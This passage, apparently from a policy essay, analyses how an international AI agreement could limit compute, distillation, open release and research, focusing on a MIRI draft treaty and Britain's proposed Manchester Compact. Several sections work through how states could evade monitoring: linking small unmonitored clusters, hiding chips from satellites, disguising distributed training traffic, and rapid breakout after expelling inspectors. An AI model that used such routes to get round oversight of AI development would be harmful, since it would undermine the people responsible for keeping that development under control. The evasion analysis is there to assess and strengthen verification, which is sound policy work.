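6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at $5.6 million. Turning the base model into R1 took 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000, about 5 percent of that cost. Both figures leave out earlier experiments. The American agencies call the $5.6 million figure misleading because it also leaves out the cost of distilled data.

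Reinforcement learning works best where software can mark the answers. R1 scored 79.8 percent on the AIME mathematics exam, compared with 39.2 percent for V3, and its programming contest rating was 2029, compared with 1134. The gains were much smaller on a test of general knowledge, from 88.5 to 90.8 percent, and on one of practical software engineering, from 42.0 to 49.2 percent.

Reinforcement learning also needs a good model to start from. When DeepSeek tried it on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters, the models did not improve meaningfully on AIME, while larger ones did. A cap low enough to keep base models weak would therefore restrict this route as well. But a 7-billion-parameter student distilled from R1 scored 55.5 percent on AIME, so a developer with access to a strong teacher could overcome that limit.

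The share of compute that goes to reinforcement learning has risen above 5 percent. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it showed a chart in which reinforcement learning used about as much compute as pretraining.

Users can also add compute by letting the model reason for longer. Extra compute helps a model much more if training has taught it to check and correct its own work. On competition problems from 2024, R1 wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning and solved 61.8 percent, while GPT-4o wrote 711 tokens and solved 24.7 percent. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised R1's AIME score from 79.8 to 86.7 percent, but GPT-4o's only from 9.3 to 13.4 percent.

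Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so one of R1's long answers took roughly

2 × (37 × 10⁹) × 8,793 ≈ 6.5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP.

A run at a 10²⁵ FLOP cap uses as much compute as 15 billion such answers, so no inspector could usefully count compute one answer at a time.

Toby Ord argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that if developers get more of their gains from computation at the time of use, training compute becomes a worse guide to what a model can do, and thresholds based on it lose much of their purpose. But he also pointed out that stolen or released weights would then matter less, because whoever held them would still have to pay for that computation. This supports limiting the total number of chips a state has, because such a limit restricts running models as well as training them.

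### The comparison with spent fuel

Like spent reactor fuel, a model's outputs come from a permitted activity and become dangerous after one more step. For spent fuel that step is reprocessing, and for outputs it is training another model on them. The JCPOA required Iran to send Arak's spent fuel abroad and banned reprocessing plants.

Neither measure carries over well. Iran would have given up the spent fuel it shipped abroad, but a company that sends an answer to a customer can keep a copy, and so can everyone the customer passes it to. The R1 data set would take up perhaps 20 gigabytes, less than many phones hold. Spent fuel is also waste that few people want, while AI companies sell answers to millions of users. The final step needs no shielded plant, only a server that looks like any other.

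The comparison does hold for the order of defences. If outputs cannot be contained, an agreement has to rely more on controlling the next step, and large-scale reinforcement learning is the part of that step inspectors can see best.

### Protecting weights and limiting access

Security is the least controversial measure, because developers want to protect their model weights anyway. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the research organisation RAND, proposed five levels of protection, the highest meant to withstand the most capable states. An agreement could also forbid states to acquire one another's weights, much as the JCPOA barred Iran from buying plutonium as well as making it. Verifying security is harder, since a government would have to show a rival how it guards its most valuable models.

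Limits on access would protect a model's outputs. The American agencies advise companies to share information on suspicious use and to alter their responses subtly when they suspect distillation, though customers who are wrongly suspected would also get worse answers. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) proposes avoiding this by making the answers sent to different accounts depend on one another. Each user still gets normal answers, but someone who pools many accounts gets less varied ones, and in tests the resulting student models performed worse. Companies can also hide a model's reasoning, but *The Distillation Game* found that student models still learn something from summaries of it.

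Lambert thinks fully preventing distillation is almost impossible while companies sell access to their models. A company could keep its best model for its own products, or for a few trusted customers, but it would lose sales. In mid-2026, American law did little to prevent distillation. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, reported that export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation. China may also see limits on distillation as protectionism. An analysis from Fudan University (2026) describes the White House memo as an effort to keep the competitive order "aligned with America's own interests".

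### Counting compute after training

An agreement could count the compute used for reinforcement learning and for producing training data toward a model's total. That would cover models like Grok 4, but it would hardly have affected R1, whose total would have risen only from 3.3 to about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the AI Act have the same problem. Their rule of thumb is that a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. Another company could have turned V3 into something like R1 with about a sixth of that threshold.

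A stricter rule would count the teacher's compute towards the student's total, so the total for the distilled 32-billion-parameter model would include R1's 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. But V3's training data included ordinary web pages containing answers from OpenAI's models. Negotiators would therefore have to exempt accidental distillation, and a developer could then claim that deliberate copying was accidental.

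### Rules on open release

The case for open release is strong. DeepSeek argues that small distilled models bring AI to people who cannot afford large ones. Users can run an open model without sending private data to a company or depending on one that may raise its prices or cut them off. Outside researchers can examine the weights and find faults the developer missed. Much of the evidence on distillation comes from experiments with open Qwen and Llama models. Even the Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, which warns about military uses, accepts that ordinary distillation is good for competition.

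These benefits are a reason against a general ban, but they don't require a developer to release its strongest model immediately. A rule could require tests before release, or make developers offer a model as a monitored service for a year before publishing the weights. The tests would have to cover what the model could do after cheap further training and with longer reasoning. V3 scored half as high as R1 in competition mathematics, so a test of V3 alone would have missed that improvement.

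Such a rule would be easy to monitor, because a public release is visible to everyone. But by the time an inspector reported a breach, thousands of people might have the file.

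## Draft AI agreements that limit more than compute

Most published plans for an AI agreement focus on chips. The most detailed one that also limits research comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, whose staff think that superintelligent AI built with present methods would probably kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) has fifteen articles, each with a commentary. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and other states would join later. Scher and colleagues admit that governments lack the political will for it today.

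### Limits on training and chips

Article IV forbids anyone to train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, or to add more than 10²³ FLOP of further training to a finished one. All training on a model that predates the agreement falls under the second limit. Only runs above 10²² FLOP need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, who must be present in the data centre. For these runs, the developer must show the inspectors all its code and data, and may use only methods on an approved list.

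These limits are well below current practice. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the draft would have forbidden it. Scher and colleagues set the ceiling low because nobody can predict how large a training run would produce a dangerous model. They cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which required the naval powers to scrap warships they already had.

Article V covers any cluster with the computing power or memory of more than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, connected by links faster than 25 Gb/s, or "networked to perform workloads together". States would have 120 days to move all such clusters into declared sites, though a timetable in the appendix allows two years for the smallest. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely.

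The 16-chip threshold is meant to make a forbidden run on unmonitored hardware too slow to be worth trying. The table uses the draft's assumption that the chips run at half their top speed with 8-bit numbers.

| Limit | FLOP | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring begins | 10²² | 7.3 days |
| Ban on further training | 10²³ | 73 days |
| Ban on any training | 10²⁴ | 2 years |

One legal, unmonitored cluster would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, which is probably long enough to deter people. But it could exceed the limit on further training in about 73 days, which is too short to deter them. Eight such clusters working together could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in three months, with about $4 million of chips. Article V forbids linking clusters this way, but no inspector would be on site.

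### Monitoring and enforcement

A new Coalition Technical Body would track chips from the factory to a declared site, and production would stop at any factory it could not monitor. At the sites, it could use resident inspectors, cameras, and measurements of power and network traffic. It could also rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results matched. If it still could not tell what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

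The technical body could also slow the connections between chips. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster links than running a finished model does, so slow links would block training while still allowing finished models to run. Training methods that need less communication between chips weaken this limit, which is one reason the draft restricts research on them.

A state accused of cheating would have five days to explain itself. If its explanation did not satisfy the accuser, the Executive Council, made up at first of the United States and China, could order an inspection. The state would have to open the site within 24 hours, whereas the JCPOA allowed up to 24 days. The Council could then call for sanctions or require a violator to give up hardware.

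Article XII goes much further and lets a member, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb facilities that are being used to develop superintelligence, even in a country that never joined. The other members agree not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues argue that stating this openly strengthens deterrence and allows the text to set conditions on the use of force. They cite the June 2025 strikes on Iran as a precedent. A strike that destroys chips may still leave a copy of the trained model on a disk somewhere else.

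The draft also leaves states very little time to respond to open cheating, because it lets members keep their chips. If a government expelled the inspectors from a site with 100,000 H100s, it could complete a 10²⁴ FLOP run in under three hours and a 10²⁶ FLOP run in about 12 days. Scher and colleagues accept that destroying the chips and their factories might extend that response time to a decade or more. They chose to keep the chips so people could keep using existing AI, and they rely on monitoring and the threat of force to prevent a breakout.

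### What the draft does about each route

| Route | Articles | Possible signs of a breach | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many sites | IV, V, VIII | sales records, informants, network traffic | groups of small clusters |
| Better algorithms | IV, VIII, IX | interviews, job changes, unfamiliar code | small experiments |
| Existing models | IV | checks at declared sites | cheap distillation, models already released |

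The draft handles scattered training better than a simple rule about sites would, because its FLOP limit applies to the whole run. Its cluster rule would also have caught most of Covenant-72B, the largest public example, because each group in that run needed at least eight B200 chips, together equal to about 18 H100s. Consumer graphics cards like those used for Pluralis-8B would be harder to catch, since only the phrase about shared workloads covers them. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) suggests that internet providers could look for the traffic patterns of a distributed run, but adds that a competent adversary might disguise them.

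Article VIII restricts research on algorithms that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts research on distributed training, better AI chips and new ways to manufacture them. A division of the technical body would decide which work is banned and which may continue under supervision. States could not fund, teach or publish banned research.

Article IX lets American and Chinese officials interview researchers, follow where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Checking the code for large runs against the approved list of methods is more concrete. If inspectors find an unfamiliar technique, somebody has probably done forbidden research. But nobody reads the code for runs below 10²² FLOP, and Patel and Han found large efficiency gains with runs of only 10¹⁹ FLOP. An unmonitored 16-chip cluster could do a run that size about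 every ten minutes, or 50,000 a year.

The limit on further training would have stopped DeepSeek from turning V3 into R1, which took roughly 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP if compute rose in line with cost. The limit would still have let anyone distill R1 into the 32-billion-parameter student, which took a quarter of the compute at which monitoring begins.

The wording also seems to give developers an incentive to start again, because a student model trained from scratch on an old model's answers would come under the 10²⁴ limit rather than the stricter limit for existing models. The technical body could fix this for larger runs by leaving distillation off the approved list.

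People could keep using models that are already public, because Scher and colleagues see no practical way to stop them. They thought this was safe because, in August 2025, those models did not seem able to speed up AI research much. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that newer models can.

If models can do such research, the states in an agreement have to monitor their use as well as their training. Barnett considers monitoring use much harder, because a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train may run on only a few. A state also could not prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy of a model. Barnett therefore wants governments to act before anyone trains a dangerous one.

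### Narrower designs and the problem of hidden chips

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and verification schemes from 2024 and 2025. Four set a ceiling on training compute. The Scher draft has the lowest, at 10²⁴ FLOP. Al Ramiah and colleagues' plan for a "pause button" would ban training above 10²⁵ FLOP, while Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* would ban it above 10²⁷. This thousandfold range equals more than six years of algorithmic progress if the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months.

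*A Narrow Path* also limits computing speed to 10¹⁹ operations a second. At that speed, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take more than three years. The limit would therefore give other states time to respond to a breakout, much as the cap on centrifuges did in Iran.

The other four works propose verification schemes but set no ceiling. All four include on-site inspectors, short-notice inspections and a register of chip locations. Of the eight works, only the Scher draft and an earlier scheme by Scher and Thiergart include monitoring where researchers work.

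Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification into preventing misuse of known chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones. They expect the first two to remain feasible even if the compute limit has to fall, because inspectors can follow each chip individually. Finding hidden chips gets much harder as the forbidden clusters get smaller.

Satellites can usually pick out a site with 10,000 H100s by its cooling equipment. With 1,000, the equipment looks like the rooftop units on hospitals and hotels, and 100 H100s would fit in a shipping container. In the study behind the 10,000 figure, software that searched satellite images for data centres found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. This is one study using public data, and intelligence agencies may do better. But 1,000 hidden H100s could finish a 10²⁴ FLOP run in 12 days.

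Sales records can help find hidden sites, but outsiders may be unable to identify the owners of about a million of the world's 20 million AI chips. The proposals by Al Ramiah and colleagues and by Aguirre include no measures for finding hidden sites. Koopmanschap and Barten also leave open how the United States and China would each check that the other was enforcing the rules at home.

### Is it enough to control chips?

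There is a good argument that governments could control the supply of AI chips, because so few companies can make them. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all advanced logic chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds, and three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need. Governments could track every new chip from the factory, or stop production if they had to.

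Chips hidden before the agreement would also lose their value, because they typically last only a few years and every legal replacement would be registered. An agreement based on chips should therefore become more effective over time, and nobody would have to police what scientists think or write.

Algorithms might improve faster than the hidden chips wear out. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a run of 10²² FLOP, which would need no approval, could match one of 10²⁴ FLOP today. Barnett cites estimates of between threefold and sixtyfold a year, and at sixtyfold the same gain would take about 13 months. Progress might be slower under a cap if, as Gundlach and colleagues found, much of it depends on scale, but it would continue.

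Progress also sometimes jumps well ahead of its average rate. The transformer alone may have been worth about two years of ordinary progress, and a similar discovery could undermine limits on compute with little warning. So could an approach to AI that needs few chips. Barnett concludes that governments would probably need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months.

### Can an agreement limit research?

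Inspectors cannot verify a ban on AI research the way they can confirm that a reactor is empty. Scher and colleagues concede that a few researchers with ordinary computers might develop a new kind of AI unnoticed. Interviews reveal only what people are willing to say, and AI systems that do research have no employment records to follow. A dishonest state could close its public laboratories but keep a small group working on a military base, which would give it an advantage over states held back by obeying the ban.

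The draft could do serious harm to science even if everyone obeyed it. It exempts work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, but those fields often advance by borrowing general methods, which it restricts. It also restricts more efficient chips, which would save a great deal of electricity. Researchers would have to accept questioning by foreign officials, and teachers would need to know which parts of their subject had become illegal.

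In the United States, a ban on publishing would also face a constitutional challenge. The nearest test came in 1979, when the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article that claimed to reveal the secret of the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never ruled on whether such a ban violates the First Amendment.

Supporters of research limits reply that few people can do this work. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and in 2025 the head of an Amazon AI laboratory said he would trust fewer than 150 people with the computing budget for a leading model. Barnett argues that other states might notice if such people disappeared into a secret programme. Most researchers want legal, paid work, so a ban on funding and publication would stop many of them without inspections.

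This reply is convincing for companies, which employ thousands of people and need customers, but much weaker for governments, which can order people to keep quiet. So research limits would probably slow progress without giving the United States or China much proof that the other had stopped.

Whether the delay is worthwhile depends largely on how dangerous the research is. Scher and colleagues assume at least a 10 percent chance of human extinction, which would seem to justify almost any restriction. Someone who thinks the chance is a thousand times smaller could accept all their technical arguments and still reject Article VIII.

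### Secrecy and restraint in the nuclear age

Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making nuclear weapons was secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, produced it. Officials then decided what to release, and the draft would give its technical body a similar role. Since 1951 the US government has also been able to order inventors to keep their patent applications secret, and it has done so hundreds of times for cryptography.

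Scientists have sometimes withheld research voluntarily. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues not to publish results on uranium fission that could help Germany build a bomb. A team in Paris published anyway, which weakened the effort, and American physicists did not organise a general silence until 1940. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that the papers had stopped, inferred that the Americans were probably working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to say so.

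Biologists had more success at the Asilomar conference of 1975, where they agreed on safety rules for combining DNA from different organisms and ruled out some of the most dangerous experiments. But those rules mostly restricted how they did the research, whereas Article VIII would stop whole lines of work, perhaps for decades.

Governments can also pay people to do other work. From 1994, an international centre funded peaceful projects for former Soviet weapons scientists so that they would not sell their skills. The draft might put thousands of AI researchers out of work, so it would need a similar programme.

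Scher and colleagues say that precedents show such measures are possible, but do not show that the measures would work for AI. The nuclear record supports their caution, because the chemistry of reprocessing became public anyway.

### What governments have proposed

No government plan described here comes close to the draft. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a "Manchester Compact" on AI, which Britain will promote when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes him saying self-improving AI "has come a lot closer in recent months".

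The Prime Minister's Office's announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), lists four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

None of these guardrails limits compute or research. One advantage is that a duty to keep a model under control applies however the developer made it, so a distilled model and one trained across 20 sites would fall under the same duty. But the guardrails do not define a breach, and a developer that hid a model would escape all of them. Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish more detailed standards before the next G20 meeting.

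Britain has limited power to bring about an agreement. Burnham had already offered Britain as an honest broker in September, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) points out that the plan needs the United States and China to take part. Britain also has no dedicated AI law to offer as a model, because it is putting international agreement first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

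The Compact could still be a first step. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the draft describes a gradual path on which the United States and China would begin with joint declarations and limited information sharing, later notify each other of large training runs, and only then negotiate limits. Britain's proposals on openness and incident reports belong near the beginning of that path.

### Who would settle new cases?

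The draft would need interpreting almost at once. For example, it is unclear whether volunteers' computation counts towards the limit when they generate answers for a reinforcement learning run at another company's data centre. The JCPOA parties took questions of interpretation to the Joint Commission. Under the draft, such questions would go to the technical body, whose research division would also answer questions from individual scientists.

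In an emergency, the technical body's director could immediately change the compute limits, the cluster size or the boundaries of banned research for up to 30 days. The body could also allow runs above 10²⁴ FLOP for purposes such as medicine or self-driving cars. Inspectors would then have to check the use of those runs instead of their size, as with the oversized hot cells in Iran.

The Executive Council has the final say and decides only by consensus, so while the United States and China are its only members, either could block an inspection on its own territory or a finding that it had cheated. On the Joint Commission, five of the eight members could order access to a site over Iran's objection. Scher and colleagues say they modelled their inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its executive council votes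 to stop it.

This is a serious flaw, since these are the two states whose cheating would matter most. Each would still have its own intelligence agencies, and Article XII would still let it act alone. But the text gives it few options between making an accusation that goes unanswered and threatening sabotage or attack. A rule that neither state could veto an inspection of itself would help, though both would be reluctant to accept it.

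### What would a state get in return?

Iran was to get sanctions relief and help with a working reactor. Under the draft, members would get permission to own, make and use AI chips under supervision, while other states would normally be unable to buy them. Sales between members would normally be allowed. China could therefore get easier access to chips that American export controls have restricted, though it would need American consent to import chipmaking machines.

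Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would give up its lead in AI. In return, it would mainly gain confidence that China had stopped too, so the weaknesses in verification make signing less valuable to it.

Smaller states would have less to give up and almost no say. The Council could amend the agreement without their votes, although Council members would also pay the regular budget. The draft mentions security and access to AI infrastructure as further benefits, and its appendix suggests pooling resources so that countries do not each need their own AI programme. It does not specify how much computing power a new member would receive, or when, whereas Iran had a design for its reactor and a list of the governments that were supposed to help build it.

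A state that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice, then hand over or disable all its large chip clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment. That would discourage withdrawal, but a government that expected AI to become central to its economy might refuse to join on those terms.
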